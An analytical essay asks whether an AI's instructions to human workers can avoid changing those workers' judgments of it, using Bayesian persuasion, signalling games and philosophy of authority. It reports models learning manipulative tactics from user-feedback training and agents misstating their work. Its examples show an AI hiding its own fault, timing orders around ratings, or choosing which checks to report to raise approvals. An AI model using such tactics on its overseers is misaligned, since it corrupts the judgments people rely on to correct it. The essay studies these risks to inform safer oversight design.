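# Whether an AI's Instructions to a Person Can Avoid Also Changing That Person's Beliefs

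## The claim, and an example to test it on

Some AI systems get work done by sending instructions to people. An instruction here means any message meant to get a person to do something, whether it is worded as an order, a request or a recommendation. People also judge these systems. They approve plans, correct mistakes, give ratings and, if necessary, switch the system off. Many AI safety researchers rely on that judgment as a safeguard, because nobody can yet guarantee how a capable system will behave. Some proposed designs would therefore let an AI direct what people do while keeping it from influencing how those people judge it.

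The inseparability claim is the objection that no such design can work, because nobody can direct a person without also changing what that person believes. An order reveals something about its sender and the situation that prompted it, and carrying it out can change the person following it. Whether the claim is true depends largely on how strongly it is stated.

### Workers and overseers

A person acts as a worker when they carry out what the AI asks, and as an overseer when they judge, correct or approve the AI. AI systems need workers largely because they can't do physical work themselves. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a startup that AI agents (systems that pursue a task on their own over many steps) use to find people for physical jobs. Its site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour.

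A company can give the two roles to different people, but whoever carries out an instruction is usually well placed to notice if it is a bad one. In Stockholm, the startup Andon Labs runs an experimental café under an AI agent called Mona. *The barista is human*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Mona hires staff, manages the stock and messages the baristas on Slack. The baristas do the physical work and also correct Mona's plans. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's stranger purchases.

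Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, where the roles of worker and overseer were more separate. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that the shop's AI manager recommended parting ways with an employee, and that other people reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. But the reviewers carried out the dismissal themselves, so they were both workers and overseers for that one act.

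A consumer chatbot's user can both follow its instructions and rate the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that some users asked for word-for-word scripts for personal messages and apparently sent them as written. In the feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. Severe potential was rare (fewer than one conversation in a thousand), and potential is not the same as harm. Still, the approval of people who follow an AI closely seems a doubtful measure of whether they should follow it.

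The doubt becomes a practical problem once developers train on such approval, because training then rewards whatever raises the rating. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but experience with deployed models supports the same concern. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models already in public use, describes rejecting predicted thumbs-ups as a direct training target, in part because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

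A designer may worry more about weakened oversight than about inflated ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, in scenarios where people lose control of an AI, manipulation could help the system evade oversight. An overseer whose opinion the AI has shaped is a poor check on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of AI wears down the capacities people need for oversight, though more slowly than a single order has its effect.

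This is why an influence-blind design is appealing. In such a design, neither the AI's training nor its planning selects outputs for their effect on its overseers' judgment, typically because the designer has removed the incentive to influence them.

### A technician and four repair orders

Google's data centres once used an arrangement close to the one in dispute. From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling adjustments, which human operators vetted and implemented. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators said they learned better ways to work from the system, such as spreading the cooling across more units. So the recommendations changed the operators' beliefs as well as the cooling, and the operators seem to have been glad of it. They were less happy about the work involved, and Google later let the AI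 control the cooling directly under their supervision.

A simplified, invented case makes the inseparability claim precise enough to check. A technician at a data centre carries out an AI's repair orders and rates the AI every Friday. One room overheats. The fault has four equally likely causes: the pump, the filter, a sensor, or a wrong setting that the AI made. Each cause has its own repair order. The technician knows which order goes with which cause, and trusts the AI to diagnose the fault correctly and send the matching order.

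| Actual cause | Order | Her probability that the AI was at fault, before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | "Replace the pump" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Filter | "Clean the filter" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sensor | "Replace the sensor" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong setting by the AI | "Restore the setting" | 0.25 | 1 |

A person's prior is the probability she gives a claim before receiving a message, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the prior times the chance of the message if the claim is true, divided by the overall chance of the message. The prior that the AI was at fault is 0.25. "Restore the setting" is certain to come if the AI was at fault, and it comes in a quarter of all cases, so the posterior is 0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1. None of the other orders can come if the AI was at fault, so the posterior after any of them is 0.

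These jumps cancel out over many faults. Her opinion moves to 1 a quarter of the time and to 0 three quarters of the time, so it averages 0.25, which is where she began. As long as she understands the sender's policy (its rule for choosing a message in each situation), the orders make her opinion more accurate without making it kinder or harsher on average. To shift the average, the AI would have to depart from the policy she thinks it follows.

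Entropy measures how uncertain she is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and four equally likely causes have 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Once the order arrives, she knows the cause, so the entropy is zero.

Mutual information is the average drop in entropy about one variable that comes from learning another, and it is zero if the two are independent. Every order settles what the cause was, so the order carries 2 bits about the cause. It also settles whether the AI was at fault, which has a probability of 0.25. The entropy of that question is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits, so the order carries 0.811 bits about the AI's fault, on average. "Restore the setting" gives her 2 bits by telling her that the AI was at fault. Each of the other orders gives her 0.415 bits by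 telling her that it was not, and she receives one of them 75% of the time.

Subtracting 0.811 from 2 leaves 1.189 bits, which concern only whether the pump, the filter or the sensor failed. A designer who wanted to direct the technician's actions without changing her opinion of the AI would send only those 1.189 bits. That is impossible with these four orders and a technician who knows what they mean, because one of the repairs exists only to undo the AI's own mistake. The figures would change with different orders or a technician who knew less. They also measure only how much she learns, and a forgiving technician might learn that the AI was to blame but still give it the same rating as last week.

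### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the inseparability claim is that every instruction changes some belief, even if the only change is that the person now believes the AI gave the instruction. This is true but trivial, and advocates of an influence-blind design have no reason to deny it. A ringing doorbell changes a belief in the same sense.

The claim becomes interesting when it is about oversight and says that every useful instruction changes beliefs that bear on how a person should judge the AI. The technician's case fits this version, but one case cannot establish "every", and a small change to the story seems to produce a counterexample. Suppose that a human engineer makes all the settings and never makes a mistake, so that only the pump, the filter and the sensor can fail. The order now carries 1.585 bits about the cause and none about whether the AI was to blame,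 since the technician had already ruled that out. A defender of the claim can reply that oversight covers more than blame for one fault. If the technician opens the pump and finds nothing wrong with it, she learns something about the AI's competence. But she learns this from the pump, not from the order. The dispute depends on which beliefs count as bearing on oversight, and if a defender counts all of them, the claim is again as broad as it was in the doorbell example.

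A model of advice can easily leave this version out. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a person who sometimes does what the AI directs and otherwise acts as though no message had come. The share of occasions on which the person obeys grows with use. Oberman says explicitly that this leaves out what a person might infer from the advice. For example, a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and take another route altogether. The technician makes the same kind of inference when she draws a conclusion about the AI from "restore the setting."

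The strongest version of the claim is that an AI can choose among instructions for their effect on its overseers' beliefs. To do this, the AI needs at least two acceptable instructions that would lead the overseer to believe different things, and it must be able to predict that difference. It also needs some tendency to act on the prediction, which training on ratings could give it. The basic example leaves the AI almost no choice, because each cause has one correct instruction. But suppose the wrong setting does its damage slowly enough that the repair can wait over a weekend. The AI can then send "restore the setting" on Friday, an hour before the technician fills in her rating, or on Monday, four days before the next one. Either instruction would be truthful and would fix the fault.

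The oversight version does not imply selection, in which an AI chooses instructions for what they reveal about it. A smoke alarm gives residents information about the cook, but it does not go off in order to affect the cook's reputation. If AI instructions could likewise reveal things about the AI without the AI ever choosing them for that reason, the oversight version would be true and influence-blind designs would still be viable. Advocates of those designs can therefore concede a good deal about belief change, as long as they can defend their position on selection.

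### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A belief can change without anyone intending it to, as the technician's did when she walked into the hot room. A message informs her when it gives her evidence and her belief changes as much as the evidence warrants. It persuades her when the sender chose it to change her belief. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing her reasoning.

Published definitions of persuasion and manipulation differ slightly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts as persuasion any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. In that sense every instruction is persuasion, because instructions aim at behaviour, and the inseparability claim would be true by definition. The question stays open under the narrower sense, in which the sender aims to change a belief. The same paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which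 has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and treats the boundary with legitimate influence as hard to draw.

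The technician's orders show why. When the AI tells her to restore a setting because the setting is wrong, it informs her. If it attaches a temperature log to convince her that the pump is sound, it persuades her with evidence she can check. If it tells her to clean the filter in order to hide its own mistake, it manipulates her on either definition. Delaying a repair until Monday for the sake of Friday's rating is probably manipulation too, because the AI hides its reason for the delay from her. Checking messages for truth will catch the false filter order but miss the delay, because she could verify every word of Monday's order and find nothing wrong.

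Developers' standards tend to permit some belief change. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a constitution, a written set of principles for a model's conduct, that allows the model to try to influence the beliefs of the people it answers to "through legitimate means". An influence-blind design is stricter because it forbids choosing outputs for their effect on overseers' judgment, even by honest means.

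### A belief change worth keeping

When the technician reads "restore the setting", she comes to believe something true that an overseer ought to know. A designer could protect the technician's opinion of the AI by making the orders independent of whether the AI was at fault, which would reduce the 0.811 bits to zero. Her estimate would then stay at 0.25 after every breakdown. On Friday, if she had only the orders to go on, she would rate the AI as highly after a fault it had caused as after a clogged filter.

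She would also depend more on what the AI reported about itself, and *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) warns that dishonest reporting can undermine the information that human control relies on. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, classifies 679 cases as agents misstating what they had done. In one of them, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. Such cases don't show an intent to deceive, but they still mislead an overseer who has only the report to go on. A repair order is harder to fake, because if the AI sends her to clean the filter when its own setting is wrong, the room stays hot.

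## Whether a command has to work by changing beliefs

The technician found out whose fault the breakdown was by reasoning backwards from the order to its cause. If she had just restored the setting and gone home, the room would still have cooled, and she would have had no opinion about who got the setting wrong. An advocate of influence-blind design may find this encouraging, because it suggests that an order can work without changing the technician's beliefs about the fault, and that whatever she infers from it is a by-product. Philosophers of authority, linguists and game theorists have all tried to separate directing people from informing them, and the case that the two differ in kind draws on all three fields.

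### Doing something because someone said so

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguished command from counsel. He defined a command as telling someone to do something "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Counsel comes with reasons based on the benefit to the person being advised, who has to find them convincing in order to follow it. A person obeying a command only has to know who gave it.

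Philosophers of law say that a command gives a content-independent reason to act, one that doesn't depend on the merits of the act. A soldier ordered to dig a trench by the road has a reason to dig it there, and he would have had the same reason to dig it by the river if the officer had ordered that. He can think the trench is pointless before the order and still think so while digging it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes his view that an authority's decision should replace some of a person's other reasons, rather than be weighed alongside them as an ordinary consideration would be. Suppose the technician suspects the pump, and the AI orders her to clean the filter. If she treated the order as one more consideration, a strong enough suspicion would outweigh it and she would replace the pump. If she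 follows Raz, she cleans the filter and still suspects the pump. The order changes her action without changing her opinion, as an influence-blind design requires.

Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, distinguishes three ways one person can give another a reason. Epistemic reason-giving points out a reason that already existed, as when a friend reminds an angry man that insulting a colleague will sour the whole department. Triggering changes the facts so that a general reason now applies to a particular case. When a grocer raises the price of milk, her customers' general reason to save money gives them a reason to buy less milk. Enoch's example of robust reason-giving is asking someone to read his mediocre draft on a subject that doesn't interest them. They had no reason to read it before, and now they have one because he asked.

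In a robust attempt, the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason to act and communicates that intention. He also intends her to recognise it and her reason to depend on that recognition. The attempt succeeds only if she recognises his intentions and lets them play a suitable part in her reasoning. She must also have some prior reason to do what he asks, so Enoch concludes that robust reason-giving is probably a special kind of triggering. He notes that H. L. A. Hart had already analysed commands similarly. Enoch's Hebrew article on authority, *סמכות ומתן טעמים* (2018), treats authority as a case of robust reason-giving in which the subject is expected to suspend his own judgment, within limits, and obey.

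On this analysis, a command has to change a belief, because nobody can act on an order without noticing it. But the hearer only has to come to believe that the speaker wants her to act, and to do so because he told her to. She doesn't need a new belief about the pump or about whether the repair is wise. This supports only the weakest version of the inseparability claim, which is also true of any signal a person notices, such as a doorbell.

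An AI's order may require even less change in belief. People can dispute whether an AI has intentions in Enoch's sense, but triggering a reason doesn't require them. Enoch points out that a mere indicator of danger gives people the same reason to act as a person's warning does. If the technician's contract requires her to carry out the AI's repair orders, each order triggers her standing reason to comply, much as a flashing light would, and she only has to believe that the order arrived.

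The weakness in this otherwise promising case for separation is that these philosophers are writing about what justifies an act. Enoch distinguishes the normative reasons that justify an act from the motivating reasons that actually move people, and he sets the motivating ones aside. An account of how the technician ought to decide doesn't settle what she will conclude. Under Raz's rule, she should not weigh her suspicion of the pump again when she decides what to do, but she can still conclude that the AI has found a clogged filter.

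Raz's defence of authority even encourages that conclusion. On his view, an authority's orders should reflect the reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. If the technician accepts the AI's authority because its orders fit the facts about the cooling system, she has good grounds to treat each order as evidence of those facts. Similarly, a soldier who thinks his officer is competent will wonder what the officer knows about the road.

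*Two Logics of Authority* distinguishes epistemic from decisionist authority by how people treat the directives they follow. Roughly, they follow an epistemic authority because they trust an expert, and a decisionist one because they accept that someone has settled the matter. Workers can treat the instruction "Clean the filter" either way. No wording can guarantee that they take it in the decisionist way, so a designer who wants this has to rely on the workers to do it.

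Some philosophers think requests work only by informing people. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, defends this epistemic account while admitting that "almost nobody likes" it. On this account, when someone asks for the salt, the hearer learns that he wants it, and she would have had the same reason to pass it if she had learned this some other way. A standard complaint, which Weltman quotes from Geoffrey Cupit, is that this makes it unclear why anyone would make a request when they could just state a wish.

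In one case from Weltman's reply, someone offers you $5 to ask Val for a book you don't want. If Val overheard the offer, your request gives Val no reason to hand you the book. If Val didn't hear it, Val has a reason from their own perspective, just as if you were sincere, although you may have none of the intentions that Enoch requires.

Even if Weltman is right, the belief a command has to change is about what the speaker wants. A worker can learn that the AI wants the filter cleaned and still think cleaning it is a waste of time.

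### What an imperative adds to a conversation

Linguists ask more narrowly what the imperative sentence itself contributes. On a common picture, an assertion updates the common ground, the body of information that people in a conversation jointly accept. On an account associated with the linguist Paul Portner, an imperative instead updates the hearer's to-do list. "Clean the filter" adds cleaning the filter to that list, and its meaning does not change the common ground. On the rival modal account, associated with Magdalena Kaufmann, the same sentence expresses the proposition that the hearer should clean the filter, with extra conditions on its use that stop it from working as a plain description.

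Ordinary usage seems to favour the to-do list account. "That's false" is a sensible reply to "You should clean the filter" but an odd one to "Clean the filter", where a person who disagreed would say "No, replace the pump." People also say "Unfortunately, you must clean the filter" but not "Unfortunately, clean the filter." Defenders of the modal account can use its extra conditions to explain why "That's false" sounds odd. If a speaker may use an imperative only when he counts as an authority on the matter, the hearer has little room to call it false.

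The accounts make different predictions about the technician. If imperatives update a to-do list, she can accept the order and still believe that the filter is clean. If they express propositions, accepting the order means coming to believe that she should clean the filter, and how much she learns depends on the standard behind "should". She learns little if the standard is what the AI has ordered, but if it is what will cool the room, she comes to believe something about the equipment. So the modal account supports the inseparability claim mainly for instructions that people understand as advice about the facts.

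Neither account rules out inference, though. Once someone has said "Clean the filter", everyone present knows that he said it, and they can ask why. The meaning of the sentence determines what the technician has to accept in order to accept the order, but she can infer more.

Schiller, in *Directing Thought*, argues that assertions are themselves a kind of directive. People can accept a claim for the purposes of a conversation without believing it, so an assertion is in effect a directive to act as though something were true. If so, directing and informing don't differ in kind, but this does little to weaken the case that an instruction can leave beliefs unchanged, because the technician could plan her day around the AI's statement that the filter is clogged and still doubt it.

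Schiller also distinguishes practical reasons, which bear on what to do, from the evidence of truth that belief characteristically responds to. A bonus for believing that the filter is clogged would be a poor basis for believing it. Similarly, an order's authority can give the technician a reason to act, but it gives her no reason to believe anything about the filter unless the order is also evidence.

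### Signals that report and direct at once

Signalling games offer a way to calculate how much evidence an order provides. The philosopher David Lewis introduced them in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention. In the simplest game, the world is in one of two equally likely states. A sender sees the state and sends one of two messages, and a receiver who sees only the message chooses one of two acts. Each act fits a different state. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the actual state and 0 if it doesn't.

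If the sender uses a different message for each state and the receiver responds to each message with the right act, they score 1 every time. Lewis called this a signalling system. There are two such systems, because either message can stand for either state. If the sender always sends the same message, the receiver can do no better than guess, and they average a half.

In a signalling system, each message identifies both the state and the act, so it carries one bit about each. Nothing in the game determines whether a message means "there is a leopard" or "climb a tree". *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger 2007) therefore says that such signals refer to pairs of states and acts, and *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke 2012) calls their meanings hybrids of assertions and directives. If human orders worked this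 way, every order would also report a state.

Yet the receiver in such a game doesn't need beliefs. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes a standard model of learning in which the receiver has an urn for each message, filled with balls that stand for acts. It draws a ball from the matching urn and performs that act. The sender chooses messages in the same way, from an urn for each state. Whenever the act fits the state, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn, and over many rounds they can learn a signalling system. The receiver then follows every message correctly, although it consists only of urns. So a command can work without changing any beliefs. The message still carries one bit about the state, which a technician can use but the urns can't.

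Lewis suggested that orders and reports differ in who has to deliberate. A signal is imperative if the sender must think before sending it and the receiver must act without thinking, and indicative if the receiver has to do the thinking. Huttegger turned this into a game in which each player also chooses whether to deliberate. In one state they score only if the sender deliberates and the receiver doesn't, and in the other only if the receiver deliberates and the sender doesn't. Vervet monkeys, for example, run up trees at once when they hear the leopard alarm, which makes it look like an order, but they respond to the snake alarm by standing up and looking around. Huttegger's human example is a doctor, who usually tells patients what to do rather than what is wrong with them.

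Kevin Zollman objected, as Chen reports, that the messages in Huttegger's model still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. This is a serious problem if the model is meant to separate acting from believing. Although the model divides up the work of deliberating, the receiver can still learn the state from the message. A patient who gets a prescription for antibiotics can guess that she has an infection, even though the doctor did all the diagnosing. Likewise, the AI did the deliberating behind the technician's first four orders, but she still received two bits of information about the cause.

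### Zollman's two receivers

Zollman wanted signals that would specify the act without specifying the state. In his game, one sender signals to two receivers who have to take different acts, and the state determines which receiver should take which act. Chen describes two kinds of successful equilibrium. In an assertive equilibrium, the sender sends both receivers the same message about the state, and they respond to it differently. In a directive equilibrium, the sender sends them different messages, and both receivers follow the same rule for turning messages into acts.

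A data centre with two cooling units can serve as an example. One technician stands at each unit, and exactly one unit fails, with equal chances. Whoever is at the failed unit must switch it off, and the other technician must turn hers up. An assertive sender would tell them both "Unit 1 has failed." A directive sender would give these orders:

| Failed unit | Order to the technician at unit 1 | Order to the technician at unit 2 |
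|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | "Switch it off" | "Turn it up" |
| Unit 2 | "Turn it up" | "Switch it off" |

These messages are imperatives by Zollman's definition. "Switch it off" specifies what to do, but the message alone doesn't identify which unit failed, because one of the technicians receives it in either case. To connect this with oversight, suppose the AI controls unit 1 and a human engineer controls unit 2. Which unit failed then affects how the technicians should judge the AI.

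Suppose a technician receives the order "Switch it off" but does not know which unit she is at. If unit 1 has failed, the chance that she would get this order is 0.5, because she is equally likely to be at either unit. The overall chance of the order is also 0.5. Her posterior that unit 1 has failed is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, the same as her prior. She knows what to do but has learned nothing about whether the AI's unit failed.

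Now she sees from the number on the door that she is at unit 1. There, she is told "Switch it off" if and only if unit 1 has failed, so her posterior is 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. She has received a full bit about the state and knows that the AI's unit is the broken one. Her colleague at unit 2 can draw the same conclusion from "Turn it up." So a receiver who knows which receiver she is and knows the sender's policy learns the state. The zero comes from averaging over both receivers, so it doesn't describe what either technician learns once they know which unit they are at.

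The same correction applies to the assertive equilibrium. A technician who knows she is at unit 1 and hears "Unit 1 has failed" also knows that she must switch it off. She can infer the act from the report, just as she can infer the state from the order, so the two give her the same information.

Part of Zollman's distinction survives. The technicians can do their jobs without knowing which unit is which under the directive arrangement, because they both follow the same rule, but not under the assertive one. Orders can therefore work for people who lack the knowledge needed to decode them. But in that case their ignorance limits how much the orders change their beliefs, and even a technician who can't see the number on the door learns that the unit in front of her has failed.

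### Marking a message as an order

Real languages often mark imperatives, as English does by dropping the subject in "Close the door". Chen models this with messages in two parts. The sender sees two facts, and the receiver sees a third. One of the sender's facts determines whether the receiver's fact matters. If it doesn't matter, the sender's other fact alone determines the right act. If it does, the receiver has to combine that other fact with her own to choose.

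In the equilibria that interest Chen, one part of the message tracks whether the receiver's fact matters, and the other tracks the sender's other fact. The first part works as a marker. An imperative marker means the receiver can act at once, and an indicative marker means she should check her own fact first. About a third of the simulated players who learned to act optimally ended up with messages divided this way.

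Chen uses the game to explain the marking, but it can also be used to calculate how much orders reveal. The sender can see four equally likely combinations of facts and has a separate message for each, so every message, including the imperatives, carries two bits about what the sender saw. In this game, then, an order gives the receiver as much information about the world as a report does. It also gives her one bit about which act to take, while an indicative leaves both acts equally likely until she checks her own fact. Chen accepts that a critic could read all of these messages as indicative, and claims only that the imperative reading is plausible.

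An order can change a soldier's beliefs however carefully it is worded. "Dig a trench by the road" contains no statement about the enemy, and the soldier can obey it without forming a view about whether it is wise. But if he knows that the officer usually orders trenches when he expects an attack, the order is evidence of an attack. It may also be evidence of what the officer thinks of him. Suzuki's *Directives, expressives, and motivation* shows, in a model of supervision, that telling people what to do can reveal distrust of their ability. To prevent the first inference, the officer would have to keep his soldiers from learning when he orders trenches, or order them just as often when no attack was likely, in which case his soldiers would spend much of their time digging trenches that nobody needed.

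## What a useful instruction reveals about the world

The officer's orders to dig reveal danger because he gives them when there is danger, as he must if his soldiers are to have trenches when they need them. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose instructions are useful because it knows something the worker doesn't. This is the most rigorous argument for the inseparability claim.

### The correlation argument

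The argument assumes that the AI's choice of order depends on a fact the person doesn't know, that she knows the AI's policy, and that she can tell one order from another. By Bayes' rule, an order leaves her belief about the fact unchanged only if the AI was equally likely to give it whether or not the fact is true. Because the AI's choice depends on the fact, at least one order is more likely when the fact is true than when it is false, and receiving that order makes her more confident that the fact is true. The mutual information between the orders and the fact is therefore above zero.

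Usefulness matters to the first premise. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) considers a person whose only signal is unrelated to the state of the world. Even if she randomizes, her chance of choosing each act is the same in every state. For the technician to clean the filter more often when it is clogged, she needs a message that comes more often when it is clogged. So if her repairs fit the faults because of the AI's orders, those orders must depend on the faults.

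This premise fails when an instruction is useful for some other reason. Suppose two technicians share one ladder, and the AI picks at random which of them goes first. The instruction prevents an argument, and each learns what the other will do, but neither learns anything about the equipment. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) treats advisers who know no more than the people they advise as a special case of its theory. Managers make some decisions of this kind, such as who takes which of two equally good shifts. But a company that uses an AI because it diagnoses faults better than the staff do can't rely on this exception.

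Models of advice often assume the second premise, knowledge of the policy. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that keeps its credit-scoring rule secret but recommends actions to loan applicants, such as paying off existing debt. An applicant who gets a recommendation revises her beliefs about the secret rule. To do so, she has to know how the recommendations depend on the rule, so the model assumes that the bank commits to its recommendation policy in advance and makes that policy public.

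A person who doesn't know the policy will usually still change her mind, but based on a guess about the policy. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the country's leader dictated it. The technician could be in a similar position. Suppose she thinks that whenever the AI is at fault, it has an even chance of covering this up by telling her to clean the filter. The probability that she is told to clean the filter is then 0.25 from real filter faults plus 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 from cover-ups, so her posterior probability that the AI was at fault is 0.125 / 0.375, or one third.

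If the AI is honest, the probability she assigns to its having caused the fault is 1 in a quarter of cases, one third in another quarter and 0 in the rest. That averages 0.333, although the AI causes only a quarter of the faults. If it covers up every time, she hears "Clean the filter" after half of all faults and never hears "Restore the setting", so her average is 0.167 (ignoring that the room would stay hot). She therefore blames an honest AI too much, and blames an AI that covers up more often than she suspects too little. If she didn't know the AI's policy, its orders would still change her beliefs, but those beliefs would no longer be guaranteed to be right on average.

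The technician's ignorance may not last in any case. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models as both senders and receivers, notes that the two sides become aware of each other's strategies over a long interaction. A technician who sees what was wrong after each order is in a good position to learn what the orders mean.

The third premise is harder to avoid, because a worker who does different jobs in response to different orders normally has to know which order she has received. The premise fails when several faults share one order, or when she can carry out coded orders without understanding them.

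### Recommendations that people obey

The correlation argument shows that a useful order reveals something, but not how much. Economists have worked out how little a message can reveal and still produce a given pattern of behaviour, although most of them were studying which outcomes communication can bring about.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, imagines a trustworthy mediator. Everyone privately tells the mediator what they know, and the mediator privately recommends an act to each person. According to the revelation principle, such a mediator can reproduce any outcome that rational people could reach through any institution, while making it best for everyone to be honest and obey. The mediator uses the honest reports to work out what lies each person would have told in the original institution, how the institution would have responded, and what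 each person would then have done, and recommends that act. Nobody gains by disobeying, because the recommendation is already their own best strategy.

The argument is shorter with one sender and one receiver. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call a signal straightforward if every message is a recommended act that the receiver always follows. They show that a sender can do as well with a straightforward signal as with any other. Bergemann and Morris explain that this is because every message leads to some act, so each message can be labeled by its act. *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (2023) spells out this step by replacing all the messages that lead to the same act with one recommendation. In each state, the probability of that recommendation is the sum of the probabilities of the messages it replaces.

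Suppose the technician's pump is equally likely to fail from a worn bearing or a burnt-out motor, and she replaces the whole pump in either case. An AI that reported the exact fault would send one of five messages, two for the pump with probability 1/8 each and three others with probability 1/4 each, which carry 2.25 bits on average. If it says "Replace the pump" for both pump faults, its messages carry 2 bits on average and she does all the same repairs. She has no reason to disobey the vaguer message, because if replacing the pump is the best response to either report, it is still the best response when she doesn't know which of the two applies.

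The merged message can never be more informative than the originals. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by scrambling or discarding parts of the other signal's messages, without looking at the world again. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates Blackwell's 1953 theorem that a garbling is never worth more than the original signal to any rational decision maker, whatever she has to decide. A recommendation is a garbling of every set of messages that leads to the same acts, because it discards everything except the act.

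A bare recommendation is therefore the least informative message that produces a given pattern of voluntary behaviour. An AI can tell a person more about the world, but if she understands her instructions, it can't get the same behaviour from her by telling her less.

An auditor could calculate the floor without reading any messages. In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Mensch (2026) tests whether a hidden sender is influencing someone's choices by using the revealed posterior, the probability of a state given that the person chose a certain act. If a company's records show that the technician restored the setting every time it was wrong and at no other time, the revealed posterior is 1, and anyone who knew the policy could have inferred the AI's fault from the order. The test requires an analyst who knows what the chooser wants, which is hard to know about a real employee.

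Obedience has an unusual meaning in this literature. Bergemann and Morris call a recommendation rule obedient if nobody would do better by choosing a different act, given what they already know and what they learn from the recommendation. This is close to what Hobbes called counsel. A person obeys because the recommendation has changed her beliefs enough to make the act worthwhile. If the technician obeys because of her contract instead, her beliefs don't need to change for her to comply, but the instruction still gives her information.

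Some of the assumptions that Bergemann and Morris list behind the result fit a workplace badly. The result assumes that there is one sender and that using information takes no effort. It also assumes a single round of messages, but the technician gets orders week after week. Li and colleagues point out that the classic theory assumes a limited set of messages, while there is no limit to the ways of writing an instruction. A real order will usually reveal more than the minimum.

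### A prosecutor who cannot lie

In the technician's case, the orders moved her opinion up and down but left its average unchanged. This suggests that an AI can't make a rational overseer think better of it on average, but that limit does little to protect her decisions, as a well-known example from Kamenica and Gentzkow shows.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that chance at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. If his investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

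He can do better with a cruder investigation. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent, and it clears the other 40.

| Outcome of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's posterior of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 30 / 60 = 0.5 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 / 40 = 0 | Acquit |

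The judge now convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her reasoning is correct. Her posteriors average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which was her prior. She gets 70 verdicts right out of 100, the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. On average, the investigation gives her 0.281 bits of information about guilt, out of the 0.881 bits she would get from the whole truth. She convicts twice as often as she would if she knew the whole truth.

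Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average to the prior. For any collection of posteriors that does, there is a signal that produces it. A sender can therefore place the posteriors where they affect the decision most. The prosecutor puts 60% of his cases exactly at the judge's threshold. To keep the average at the prior, he makes her certain of innocence in the others, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

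This matters for influence-blind design because overseers often make threshold decisions, such as approving or rejecting a plan, or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI that never lies to a perfectly rational overseer could still get more approvals by choosing which checks to run before reporting the results. The prosecutor's trick doesn't work if the response moves in proportion to the belief. If the technician's Friday rating were her estimate of the chance that the AI was not at fault, its average would be 0.75 under any policy she understood, and the AI couldn't raise it by choosing a different policy. Developers who train on ratings might therefore be safer asking for a probability than for a yes or no, at least if raters reported their beliefs accurately, which is hard to do.

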